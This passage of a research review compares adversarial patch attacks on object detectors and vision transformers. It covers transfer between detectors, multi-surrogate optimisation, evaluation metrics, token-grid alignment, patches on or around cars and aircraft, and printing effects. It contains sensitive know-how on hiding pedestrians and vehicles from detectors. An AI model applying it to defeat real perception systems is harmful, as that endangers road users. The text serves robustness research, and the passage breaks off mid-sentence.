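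The table gives AP for "person" at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (digital, detection). Brackets mark the detector that the attacker queried to make the patch, so the figures without brackets in the last five rows are transfer results. The experiment has no grey or noise control. The nearest substitute is a weak attack that searched randomly over pixels and queried each target directly.

| Patch made on | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
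|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Random search on each target | (79.6) | (79.6) | (73.6) | (67.4) | (88.7) |
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | (23.2) | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 | (16.3) | 36.4 | 51.9 | 80.2 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2 | 57.7 | (28.6) | 59.3 | 77.1 |
| SSD-L | 48.7 | 50.1 | 46.3 | (37.2) | 76.7 |
| L-DETR | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 56.0 | (57.3) |

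L-DETR was hard to fool, but a patch made on it worked on convolutional detectors almost as well as patches made on those detectors worked on one another. Patches made on one convolutional detector lowered the AP of the others by an average of 44 points. They lowered L-DETR's AP by only 17 points, and random search alone achieved 7 of those. The L-DETR patch lowered the AP of the four convolutional detectors by an average of 42 points, and it lowered the AP of each of the three YOLO models more than that of L-DETR itself.

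L-DETR may be less robust than these scores suggest. Lapid and colleagues ran their method on it with eight settings, and the AP ranged from 57.3 to 77.7, so the search sometimes did no better than a transferred patch. Two white-box attacks, run with their default settings, left L-DETR with APs of 86.6 and 85.9. An attack with access to gradients should easily beat random search, so these settings probably didn't suit L-DETR. The convolutional detectors were also small, fast models, and Tiny-YOLOv3's perfect clean score suggests that its own detections served as the ground truth.

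### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

*Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 detectors, all from the YOLO family except RT-DETR, a detection transformer built for speed. The researchers made ten patches on each detector with full access to its weights, then tested all 280 patches digitally on all 28 detectors, covering both white-box and transferred attacks. Each patch was a square with sides 0.75 times the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so it covered a little over a fifth of a box two and a half times as tall as it is wide.

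The falls in mAP are shown as heatmaps, which support a ranking but not exact comparisons. Patches made on the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and those made on RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two small YOLOv8 models transferred worst. Within a series, a larger model usually produced a better patch than a smaller one. When RT-DETR was the target, patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 lowered its mAP less than patches from the newer YOLO models did.

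Patches made on RT-DETR were also weak against RT-DETR itself. Patches from almost every other group of detectors lowered RT-DETR's score more than its own patches did. If they had simply overfitted to RT-DETR, they should have been strongest against it, so the optimisation itself probably went badly. For most detectors, including RT-DETR, Bayer and colleagues minimised the highest class score among the predicted boxes, and this loss may not suit a detection transformer. However, YOLO-NAS is convolutional and had the same problem, so it is hard to attribute the problem to the transformer design.

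The study's control patches included random noise and medium grey. The noise had a negligible effect on the INRIA Person photographs but a much larger one on COCO. All the detectors were sensitive to the grey patch. Bayer and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training, where the same grey often fills the gaps around and between images. If so, a grey patch isn't a neutral control, because a detector may have learned to treat that colour as empty space.

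### Within the DETR family and beyond it

LQA showed that a patch made on DETR can transfer to five related detectors, including DINO. Nazeri and colleagues attacked versions of DETR with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, with and without the higher-resolution DC5 setting, then tested the altered images on the other versions and on Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector. They used full-image perturbations, so their results are only indirect evidence about patches.

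Their transfer rate divides the AP points that the target loses by the points that the source loses:

transfer rate = (clean AP − attacked AP on the target) / (clean AP − attacked AP on the source)

The table gives the transfer rates, in percent, for digital perturbations made on DETR with ResNet-50 and tested on other object detectors. A rate exceeds 100% if the target detector loses more points than the source detector, DETR. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step, PGD took ten steps here, and C&W searches for a small change that causes an error. KITTI is a set of driving photographs.

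| Attack and dataset | R50-DC5 | R101 | R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, COCO | 96.8 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| PGD, COCO | 109.0 | 106.2 | 109.3 | 54.8 |
| C&W, COCO | 99.1 | 89.5 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| FGSM, KITTI | 77.9 | 73.6 | 59.6 | 84.1 |
| PGD, KITTI | 92.8 | 95.8 | 98.8 | 77.6 |
| C&W, KITTI | 88.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 72.2 |

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that transfer to Faster R-CNN is limited. The PGD results on COCO clearly support this, but the FGSM results don't, because on KITTI FGSM transferred better to Faster R-CNN than to any other version of DETR.

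However, the high KITTI rates exaggerate the transfer because Faster R-CNN started with a higher clean score than the source detector. PGD reduced the source detector's score from 37.8 to 4.4, a loss of 88%. A transfer rate of 77.6% means Faster R-CNN lost about 26 points, only 47% of its clean score of 55.3.

The backbone made little difference in the PGD test on COCO. The Faster R-CNN model had a ResNet-50 backbone, like the DETR source in the table, but PGD perturbations made on DETR with ResNet-101 and DC5 transferred to it nearly as well, at 51.0%. The design of the attack mattered more. Nazeri and colleagues also developed an attack that uses the losses from DETR's intermediate decoder layers. On COCO, its transfer rate was 87.1% to 99.5% within the family but only 43.5% to Faster R-CNN, probably because it relies more on DETR's own structure than the other attacks do.

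This may also explain why the L-DETR patch transferred so well to convolutional detectors. Lapid and colleagues found the patch without gradients and searched only among realistic images, which left less room to fit it to fine details of L-DETR. But a visible patch differs from a faint full-image perturbation in many other ways, and neither study separates these explanations.

### When the attacker can query the target

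PatchBandit avoids the transfer problem by querying the target detector for each image. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method tries promising positions, adjusts the patch's pixels according to the detector's confidence scores, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as a success only if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower, a criterion the researchers call strict suppression.

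The table gives the percentage of images that met this standard (digital, query-based black-box, detection).

| Patch size | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as needed | 77.5 | 89.7 | 59.1 |
| Fixed, 160 by 160 pixels | 71.1 | 79.6 | 55.4 |
| Fixed, 80 by 80 pixels | 48.2 | 66.2 | 36.0 |

YOLOS, the ViT-based detector, was the most robust at every patch size. When the patch could grow, its median area was 8.32% of the image on both YOLOS and YOLOv5, but only 0.92% on Faster R-CNN. These results fit the pattern for L-DETR, but without a control patch it is unclear how often just covering part of the object would have had the same effect.

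It is unclear whether YOLOS also took more effort to attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues consistently report a median of 290 queries for YOLOS, but for YOLOv5 they report 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. The reported drops in confidence also conflict with the success rule. The drop for Faster R-CNN is 0.075, but strict suppression on 89.7% of images requires a median drop of at least 0.25.

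A small test ran YOLOv5 on four photographs of bottles with a printed patch, taken from 40 to 54 cm away (physical, query-based black-box, detection). In two photographs, the top prediction became "chair" or "tvmonitor". In the other two, which showed different bottles, YOLOv5 still reported a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. Neither would count as strict suppression.

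### How mAP overstates an attack

Most of these comparisons use AP or mAP, which can fall sharply even if the detector still places a box on at least part of every person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A patch may break one person's box into several overlapping fragments, or leave a single box around only part of the body. If the detector's only box covers the top 45% of a person's true box, the IoU is 0.45, just below the usual minimum of 0.5. The scoring then counts one missed person and one false detection, even though a self-driving car would still have detected something in its path.

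The attack success rate has the same weakness if it uses the same IoU threshold. Cao and colleagues therefore propose the practical attack success rate (PASR). It counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all, and an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

The table compares digital attacks on YOLOv3 that use patches made on other convolutional detectors. T-SEA is the baseline and P3A is the new method. Without a patch, mAP would be 100, because Cao and colleagues use the detector's output on unpatched images as the ground truth.

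| Surrogate and attack | mAP on YOLOv3 | PASR on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, T-SEA | 28.32 | 35.97 |
| SSD, P3A | 29.76 | 69.93 |
| YOLOv4-tiny, T-SEA | 35.14 | 47.89 |
| YOLOv4-tiny, P3A | 40.64 | 56.73 |

The top two patches have nearly the same effect on mAP, but one hides a person in almost twice as many images as the other. With YOLOv4-tiny as the surrogate, which attack is stronger depends on which of these two measures is used.

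PASR is also flawed, because it depends on how many people are in the image. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 20% of images with one person but on 49% of images with three. In a crowd, PASR can also understate the patch's success, because a box around one person may overlap someone the detector has missed, and the attack then counts as a failure. PASR therefore measures the risk of missing at least one pedestrian better than it measures how well an individual can hide.

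P3A's loss follows from the same idea. For each prediction, it multiplies the objectness score, the "person" score and the IoU with the largest person in the image, and training minimises the highest product. Minimising IoU alone didn't work, because the box stayed on the person with an IoU of about 0.6 and the confidence remained high enough for detection.

#### Padding for high-resolution images

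Attackers often optimise patches on photographs like those in INRIA, which are about 600 pixels across and show people large in the frame. In driving photographs of 1,200 pixels or more, pedestrians take up a much smaller share of the image. Enlarging the training photographs doesn't help, because people still take up the same share of each image.

P3A instead pads half of the training images, chosen at random, to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels without resizing the people. If a detector shrank a 600-pixel-high image to 416 pixels, a person 300 pixels tall would become 208 pixels tall. With padding, the same person would be 65 pixels tall. The patch shrinks in proportion, so the optimisation has to find a pattern that also works at this smaller size.

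In digital tests of object detection on seven sets of driving photographs, P3A achieved an average PASR of 58.87%, compared with 45.85% for T-SEA, when YOLOv4-tiny was the surrogate. With YOLOv4 as the surrogate, the averages were 44.88% for P3A and 40.09% for T-SEA. These improvements combine the effects of padding and the new loss.

### Training on several detectors at once

Instead of weakening one surrogate's strongest connections, as JMR does, an attacker can optimise the patch on several surrogates together. The usual objective is a weighted sum of their losses,

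p* = arg minₚ Σₘ αₘ Lₘ(p)

where Lₘ is low when the patch fools detector m, and αₘ is that detector's weight. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one detector does little for the others, so the optimisation should favour weaknesses that they share.

Equal weights don't give the detectors equal influence, because their gradients can differ greatly in size. For a patch with two pixels, each detector's gradient is a pair of numbers showing how to change the pixels' brightness to fool it. If detector A has the gradient (4, 0), making the first pixel brighter would help to fool it. If detector B has (−1, 1), a darker first pixel and a brighter second one would help. With equal weights, the step is the sum of the gradients, (3, 1), which is close to A's direction. The dot product of each gradient with this step predicts the attack's progress against that detector. It is 12 for A and −2 for B, so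 the step makes B harder to fool.

#### Aligning the gradients

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict with a joint multi-objective framework, JMOF. The framework optimises a texture for a vehicle's whole surface, so it isn't strictly a patch attack, but the same problem arises with any pattern optimised against several detectors.

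JMOF divides the texture into blocks and collects the detectors' gradients for each block as the columns of a matrix G. It then replaces them with

G′ = √λ̄ · G · M^(−1/2), where M = GᵀG

and λ̄ is an average that sets the overall size. The table of dot products between the new gradients, G′ᵀG′, is λ̄ times the identity matrix. The new gradients are therefore perpendicular and equally long.

In the two-pixel example, this turns the gradients into multiples of (5, 1) and (−1, 5). Their sum points in the direction (2, 3). The predicted progress is now 8 for A and 1 for B. The attack on A advances more slowly, but the step no longer undoes the attack on B.

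After the alignment, JMOF gives more weight to detectors that are still hard to fool. Liu and colleagues mention vision transformers as a typical case. JMOF also lowers and flattens the detectors' internal features in the vehicle's area, so that the texture depends less on any one detector's final predictions.

Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogates. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of the available detectors and repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen. They ended up with YOLOv3, a detector with a modern convolutional backbone (ConvNeXt), one with the vision transformer Swin-T, and ViTDet. But variety alone can reduce transfer. TACO, an earlier method that simply adds the surrogates' losses, normally uses YOLO models. When they gave it surrogates that were very different from one another, its patches transferred less well than those from HTCA, which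 uses a single surrogate.

Liu and colleagues report that, in the driving simulator CARLA, JMOF outperformed earlier methods on detectors held out of training (digital, transferred, detection). These included Swin-S, two detectors with PVT backbones (another kind of vision transformer) and RTMDet. Textures optimised on a single detector worked mainly on that detector and closely related ones. Swin-S is a relatively easy target for JMOF because it is a larger version of Swin-T, one of the surrogates. An attack also only had to lower the confidence for the vehicle below 50% to count as a success, a much weaker standard than PatchBandit's.

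#### AdvAD and its held-out detectors

AdvAD uses a simpler form of adaptive weighting. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, start with equal weights and update them by

αₘ ← αₘ − η · ∂L_total/∂αₘ

where η is a small step size. The total loss is the weighted sum, so its derivative with respect to αₘ is simply Lₘ. The detector with the highest loss, which is the hardest to fool, therefore loses the most weight. With weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.8 and 0.2, and η = 0.1, the new weights are 0.42 and 0.48, or about 0.47 and 0.53 after scaling them to sum to one. Repeating the update can shift the attack further and further towards the easier detector.

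This is the opposite of JMOF's rule. Zhu and colleagues want to keep detectors with large losses from dominating, whereas JMOF has already equalised the gradients, so it can give difficult detectors extra weight without that risk.

Zhu and colleagues optimised the patch on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so SSD is the only held-out detector in their main test. They also tried other combinations of detectors. The table gives mAP for digital detection tests on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.45, with the surrogates in brackets. They give no scores without a patch, but include three controls. AdvPatch, the single-surrogate baseline, is Thys and colleagues' method.

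| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| Random noise | 60.10 | 52.53 | 56.19 |
| White | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| AdvPatch, made on YOLOv5 | (25.24) | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| AdvAD, YOLOv5 and SSD | (33.09) | 33.87 | (21.00) |
| AdvAD, Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 | (28.30) | (29.03) |
| AdvAD, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | (23.61) | (29.27) | 32.08 |
| AdvAD, all three | (22.91) | (29.40) | (30.65) |

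The main version of AdvAD reduced the held-out SSD's mAP to 32.08. This is 20 points lower than with the white patch, the strongest control, and 5.4 points lower than with AdvPatch. A second surrogate didn't always help. The patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD was no better against Faster R-CNN than AdvPatch, which used YOLOv5 alone.

That combination also shows that one surrogate can dominate even with adaptive weights. Its patch was very strong against SSD but left YOLOv5 at 33.09, although YOLOv5 was one of its surrogates. The patch made on Faster R-CNN and SSD did better against YOLOv5, which was not one of its surrogates.

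The adaptive weighting contributed almost nothing. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, mAP rose by 0.29 points on YOLOv5, 0.39 on Faster R-CNN and 0.10 on the held-out SSD. Training without randomly blanking out parts of the patch weakened the attack slightly more, raising mAP on SSD by 1.02 points. Removing the classification loss improved transfer to SSD, lowering its mAP to 30.29, but weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN by about 5 points.

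AdvAD was therefore somewhat better than a single-surrogate patch against one other convolutional detector, and its weighting rule doesn't explain the gain. None of the detectors in this test was a transformer. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patches and showed detections from real scenes, but they gave no success rates for the printed patches.

### What explains the differences

Architecture best explains the differences in transfer, but the split between convolutional and transformer detectors is too crude to account for them. Transfer depends most on which detector is targeted, and then on how closely that detector is related to the surrogate.

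Detectors of the same broad type can differ widely in how well they resist patches. YOLOv4 and YOLOv3-tiny are both convolutional, but in the eight-by-eight comparison by Cao and colleagues, YOLOv4 kept an mAP of 65 to 78 under T-SEA, whichever of the eight detectors the patch came from, including YOLOv4 itself. YOLOv3-tiny kept only 11 to 43. L-DETR and YOLOS were the most resistant detectors in their respective tests, which suggests some advantage for transformers, but each test included only one transformer and a few convolutional detectors.

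Nearly all the detectors were trained on COCO, so training data can't explain the differences within most of these comparisons. The shared training data may still make transfer easier overall. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Staff and colleagues, in which attacks transferred better when the two detectors' training data overlapped more.

Training can also change robustness when the architecture stays the same. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested digital, white-box attacks on four ViT classifiers of the same size, fine-tuned to distinguish images of people from other images. The attack success rate was 40.04% for the model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, 66.40% for the one pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, 65.17% for the one pre-trained with DINOv3, and 99.97% for the one pre-trained with the original DINO method.

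Cools and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each classifier, so what they describe as transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers is the transfer of a method designed for convolutional detectors rather than of a finished patch. They didn't test any detectors. The patches took up 30% to 60% of the image, and without a noise control it's unclear how often they worked simply by covering the person.

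Input size matters mainly because it changes how large people and patches are in the detector's input. It can help explain why patches made on INRIA are less effective on driving photographs, but not why L-DETR resisted patches better than the other four detectors, since all five received images of the same size.

Patch size can matter as much as the choice of detector. In the PatchBandit test, increasing the patch's side from 80 to 160 pixels raised the success rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the detector. At a fixed size, the success rate against YOLOS was 12 to 16 points lower than against YOLOv5 and 24 to 30 points lower than against Faster R-CNN. Scores from tests with different patch sizes are therefore weak evidence of which detector is more robust.

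But patch size doesn't explain the largest contrast. LQA's small patch cut DINO's AP by nearly half. The patches that Lapid and colleagues made on convolutional detectors were probably larger, yet they cut L-DETR's AP by no more than a fifth. LQA had the advantage of gradients from DETR, a surrogate from the same family as DINO.

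## Where a patch can be placed and how it survives printing

In a digital test, the attacker can put a patch anywhere in the image and knows exactly which pixels it covers. Attention-Fool's patch, for example, was always near the same corner. A printed patch needs a surface, such as clothing, a car roof or the ground, and its position in the image changes whenever the camera or the object moves. The printer and the camera also change its colours and blur its detail.

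### The token grid

In YOLOS and the ViT and DeiT classifiers, each token starts as a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so an adversarial patch of that size fills one token completely if it lines up with the grid. If the patch shifts by 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically, it covers a quarter of each of four tokens, and the attacker fully controls none of them.

A much smaller shift can also break the attack. The projection that turns a square into a token has a separate learned weight for every pixel position. After a shift of one pixel, 94% of the patch still lies in the same square, but each pixel is multiplied by the weight for the neighbouring position. If the pattern changes sharply from pixel to pixel, the token can be very different.

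Nobody can keep a printed patch aligned with the detector's token grid to the exact pixel. With a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, turning the camera by a tenth of a degree shifts the scene by about one pixel. For tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, only one of the 256 possible offsets is exactly aligned. At a random offset, a patch the size of a token covers, on average, 56% of the token it overlaps most.

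Gu and colleagues tested this by optimising patches at one position and then moving them. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier misclassified in these digital, white-box tests. Shifts in the other direction gave similar rates.

| Shift of the finished patch | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
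| 16 pixels | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |

A patch that had moved by exactly one token kept almost half of its effect on DeiT-tiny but only about a seventh on DeiT-small, so the paper's description of it as still highly effective is generous.

A one-pixel shift also ruined the attack on the ResNets, which have no token grid. The failure therefore comes largely from optimising a patch for one exact position, whatever the architecture. The token grid accounts for the partial recovery at shifts of 16 and 32 pixels.

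Misalignment lowers the fooling rate much less if the attacker knows about it in advance. When Gu and colleagues placed 16-pixel patches at random positions, without regard to the grid, the fooling rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for aligned patches. As in the comparison by Lovisotto and colleagues, the patch's place in the frame mattered mainly for the ResNets, which were most vulnerable in the centre. This held even for photographs with the main object in a corner, so photographers' tendency to centre their subjects doesn't fully explain it.

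### Patches that work at any position

In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) trained a small convolutional network to turn random noise into a patch meant to work anywhere in an image. Each training step pastes the patch at a random position in a photograph, feeds the result to a fixed classifier, and updates the network to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to a class the attacker chose.

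The table shows how often the finished patches produced that class in images of 224 by 224 pixels (digital, white-box, classification). The third column, calculated from the grid, gives the number of 16-pixel tokens that a patch fills completely even at the worst offset. It applies only to the two ViT models.

| Patch side, pixels | Share of image | Tokens always filled | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
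|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

A patch that has to work in any position needs to be larger. At 48 pixels, the patch had nine times the area of the one Gu and colleagues used, but it rarely fooled the ViT models. Its task was also harder, because a single pattern had to work on every photograph and make the model predict one particular class.

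The ResNet results above contradict Shao's view that the need for alignment is a problem convolutional networks don't have. Brown and colleagues averaged over random positions when they made their toaster sticker, and LQA moves its patch around inside the object's box during optimisation. Shao's method also varies the patch's position, and this may explain its success, rather than the generator network. Shao didn't test a patch optimised directly over random positions, which would have separated the two explanations.

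The two studies' results for Swin differ. Gu and colleagues found Swin models about as robust as convolutional networks and suggested that a single patch can't dominate their attention, which is computed within local windows. In Shao's test, Swin-B was far easier to fool than ViT-B. Gu and colleagues used patches the size of one ViT token, so Swin's robustness may disappear when a patch is large enough to fill much of a window.

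Shao also printed patches for ViT-B/16 and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, with the camera tilted and the paper bent (physical, white-box, classification). Shao shows examples of successful attacks but doesn't report a success rate.

Neither study tested a detector. The grid problem should apply to YOLOS, but less directly to DETR because of its convolutional backbone. Even when a patch is fixed to an object, its position on the grid changes from frame to frame.

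### On the object or around it

Zhang and colleagues place JMR's patches both inside and outside the target object and don't require them to line up with tokens. A patch inside the object replaces some of the object's own tokens, while one outside can influence those tokens only indirectly. The JMR abstract doesn't give separate results for the two positions.

Patches are hard to position in drone and satellite images because the objects are so small. A patch that fits on a vehicle may cover only a few pixels, and a larger one would hide the vehicle simply by covering it. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts the pattern around the object. It cuts the outline of an aircraft out of the patch and optimises only the background, so the pattern comes right up to the aircraft without covering it. During training, it places this patch, with a picture of an aircraft in the middle,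 next to real aircraft in the photographs. The loss is the average objectness of all detected objects, so minimising it optimises the pattern to hide aircraft both on the patch and beside it.

Lian and colleagues report a strong physical effect and good transfer between detectors, including transformer-based ones. Their physical tests used scale-model aircraft standing on the printed background. Positioning a model accurately on a print is easy, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with full-size aircraft.

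#### Woo and Lee's comparison

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare patches on and around cars. Their detector is YOLOv3, a convolutional model, which they fine-tuned on overhead images of cars. The attacks are white-box. They use three layouts:

- ON is a single patch on the car's roof, about 1.19 by 0.84 metres when printed.
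- OFF consists of three strips around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.
- OFF-Side has only two strips, one on each side of the car, and appears only in the digital tests.

Their main measure is the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If sᵢ is the objectness score of car i without a patch and ŝᵢ its score with one, then for n cars

AORR = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − ŝᵢ) / sᵢ

If a car's score falls from 0.90 to 0.13, the reduction is about 86%. The table gives the digital results, with and without simulated weather in the test images. "Basic" training varies the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast. "Weather" training adds effects such as rain, fog and snow. The control is a random pattern.

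| Layout | Training | mAP | AORR | mAP, weather test | AORR, weather test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 56.22 | – | 34.15 | – |
| ON | Basic | 5.98 | 72.59 | 7.07 | 64.09 |
| ON | Weather | 4.10 | 53.76 | 6.38 | 54.44 |
| ON | Control | 20.01 | 29.06 | 16.48 | 34.75 |
| OFF | Basic | 7.46 | 85.51 | 9.52 | 78.02 |
| OFF | Weather | 4.93 | 79.37 | 6.57 | 71.80 |
| OFF | Control | 27.28 | 20.65 | 18.01 | 10.73 |
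| OFF-Side | Basic | 10.85 | 67.43 | 13.50 | 62.43 |
| OFF-Side | Weather | 5.54 | 66.46 | 12.28 | 59.36 |
| OFF-Side | Control | 39.65 | 15.66 | 28.86 | 28.49 |

The strongest layout in the digital tests depends on the measure. Woo and Lee conclude that it is OFF, which leads by AORR, but ON left a lower mAP than OFF in all four comparisons between optimised patches.

The measures can rank the same two patches differently. Suppose a detector gives two cars a score of 0.9 each. One patch lowers both scores to 0.45, while another lowers one score to zero and leaves the other unchanged. AORR is 50% in both cases. If the detector reports no false boxes and the AP calculation includes low-scoring boxes, AP stays at 100% with the first patch and falls to 50% with the second. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first patch hides both cars and the second hides only one.

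A random control pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised ON patch, so most of the 50-point fall came from covering the roof with any busy pattern. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised pattern, an explanation that fits their AORR figures better than their mAP figures.

#### The reversal outdoors

In the physical tests, ON did better than OFF. Woo and Lee credit these results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which contains the same scores and numbers of video frames. The reversal thus comes from one outdoor experiment, and the 2026 study doesn't independently confirm it.

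Du and colleagues tested physical, white-box attacks on object detection. They filmed cars from a tenth-floor balcony above a side street and from a drone above a car park. For each car, they divided the mean objectness score with the patch by the mean score without it. A lower value of this objectness score ratio (OSR) means a stronger attack.

| Scene | Car | Layout | Conditions | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
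| Side street | Grey | ON | Sun, parked | 0.251 |
| Side street | Grey | OFF | Sun, parked | 0.429 |
| Side street | Grey | ON | Shade, parked | 0.255 |
| Side street | White | ON | Sun, parked | 0.285 |
| Side street | White | OFF | Sun, parked | 0.748 |
| Side street | White | ON | Shade, parked | 0.197 |
| Car park | Grey | ON | Sun, parked | 0.509 |
| Car park | Blue | ON | Shade, parked | 0.208 |
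| Car park | White | ON | Sun, parked | 0.746 |

In Du and colleagues' digital tests in the side street, the three strips (OFF) did better than the roof patch (ON), with an AORR of 81.4% against 71.2%. Outdoors in the sun, the roof patch still reduced the scores by 75% and 72% on the two cars. The strips reduced them by only 57% on the grey car and 25% on the white one, even though together they had almost twice the printed area.

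Woo and Lee explain this by the position of the strips. OFF relies on an exact arrangement of car, strips and road, which small placement errors, changes of viewpoint or partial occlusion can disturb. A roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. This is plausible, but neither study tested it by deliberately misplacing the strips. Another possible explanation is that the strips are too narrow. A strip is less than a quarter as wide as the roof patch, so when the roof patch is eight pixels across, the strip is about two, which leaves almost no room for its pattern.

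The evidence for the reversal is weak. Du and colleagues filmed OFF in only two tests, both with parked cars in the sun, and didn't print a random control for either layout. The scene mattered as much as the layout. On the white car, a roof patch in the car park did no better than the strips in the side street, although the car-park patch had a different pattern and was filmed from higher up.

The comparison also doesn't include a transformer. Attention could carry the influence of nearby strips to the car's tokens more effectively than convolution does, or it could make the strips easier to ignore. Testing the same printed layouts on a ViT-based detector would show which happens, and JMR's mixed layout would be a natural third condition.

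#### Does simulated weather help?

Simulating weather during optimisation doesn't seem to have reliably improved the patch, and both studies conclude that it doesn't help. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, basic training gave a higher AORR for every layout, even when the test images contained weather effects. Du and colleagues found the same with ON patches in both of their scenes. But weather training gave the lower mAP in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, which favours weather training.

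Woo and Lee suggest that fog, rain and large changes of brightness pull the optimisation in inconsistent directions. Their simulation was severe, since weather alone lowered the detector's mAP from 56.22 to 34.15 and the darkening effect could turn an image almost black, leaving very little to train the patch on. Milder effects might work better. Du and colleagues printed only patches with basic training and filmed them in sun and shade, so nobody in these studies tested weather-trained patches in real rain or fog.

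### What printers and cameras change

Printers can't reproduce every colour that the optimisation may choose. The usual remedy, which Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee both use, is to add a non-printability score to the loss,

NPS(P) = Σ min_c ‖p − c‖

where the sum runs over the pixels p of the patch, and c over a list of colours that a printer can produce. Each pixel therefore pays a penalty equal to its distance from the nearest printable colour. For example, if the closest match to a pure green of (0, 1, 0) is a duller (0.1, 0.65, 0.3), the penalty is about 0.47. Both studies gave this term a fixed weight of 0.01 and never varied it, so their results don't reveal how much it helps.

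Shao's digital tests suggest that the exact colours may matter less than the pattern. Adding a constant to some of the colour channels of an 80-pixel patch lowered its success rate on ViT-B/16 only from 91.6% to about 91%. This shift probably did little harm because it preserves the contrast between neighbouring areas. With half the original range of brightness, the patch kept more than 80% of its success rate. It also tolerated moderate random noise. These tests used large patches on classifiers, and small patches on detectors may tolerate less distortion.

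Camera resolution and distance limit how detailed a useful pattern can be. The roof patch in Woo and Lee's comparison has 200 by 160 digital pixels, each printed as a rectangle about 6 by 5 millimetres. If the whole patch is 20 pixels long in the camera's image, each camera pixel averages more than a hundred of the patch's pixels, so fine detail is lost and only broad areas of colour survive.

A printed patch reflects light, so its brightness is proportional to the light falling on it. Halving the light also halves the difference in brightness between neighbouring areas, unless the camera compensates with a longer exposure. Du and colleagues prepared their patches for such changes by randomly varying brightness, contrast and noise during optimisation. Outdoors, shade had no consistent effect. The ON patch on the grey car worked equally well in sun and shade, and the one on the white car worked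 better in shade.

The camera then adjusts the exposure and white balance, reduces noise, sharpens edges and usually compresses the image, and cameras differ in how they do this. Woo and Lee cite *Revisiting adversarial patches for designing camera-agnostic attacks against person detection* (2024) as evidence that changing the camera can strongly affect an attack. Du and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains a neural network to imitate printing and photography. The attacker must first print and photograph hundreds of images, and the trained network presumably works best for that printer and camera.

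#### Matching the patch to the scene

Even a perfect print can look different from the patch that the attacker optimised. Most digital pipelines keep the patch's bright colours when they paste it into a dim or hazy photograph, but in the real scene the same light and haze would affect the patch too. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) calls this mismatch digital-to-physical visual inconsistency. The mismatch can lead the optimisation towards patterns that work only with colours the camera will never record.

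The proposed remedy is harmonisation, in which a model adjusts the pasted patch to the light and colour of the background before the detector receives the image. The optimisation then improves the patch as it would appear in that scene. Random brightness changes, by contrast, prepare a patch for many kinds of light, including some that don't fit the photograph.

The researchers tested the method on aerial object detection in 3-D scenes rendered with a graphics engine, which they chose so that they could control the environment. The experiments support the method in that setting. But they didn't use a real printer or camera, so they address the mismatch in lighting but don't measure the loss of colour in printing.

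#### Smoothness

Attackers also add a smoothness penalty, called total variation (TV), to the loss. In each colour channel, it compares every pixel p with the next pixel in both directions,

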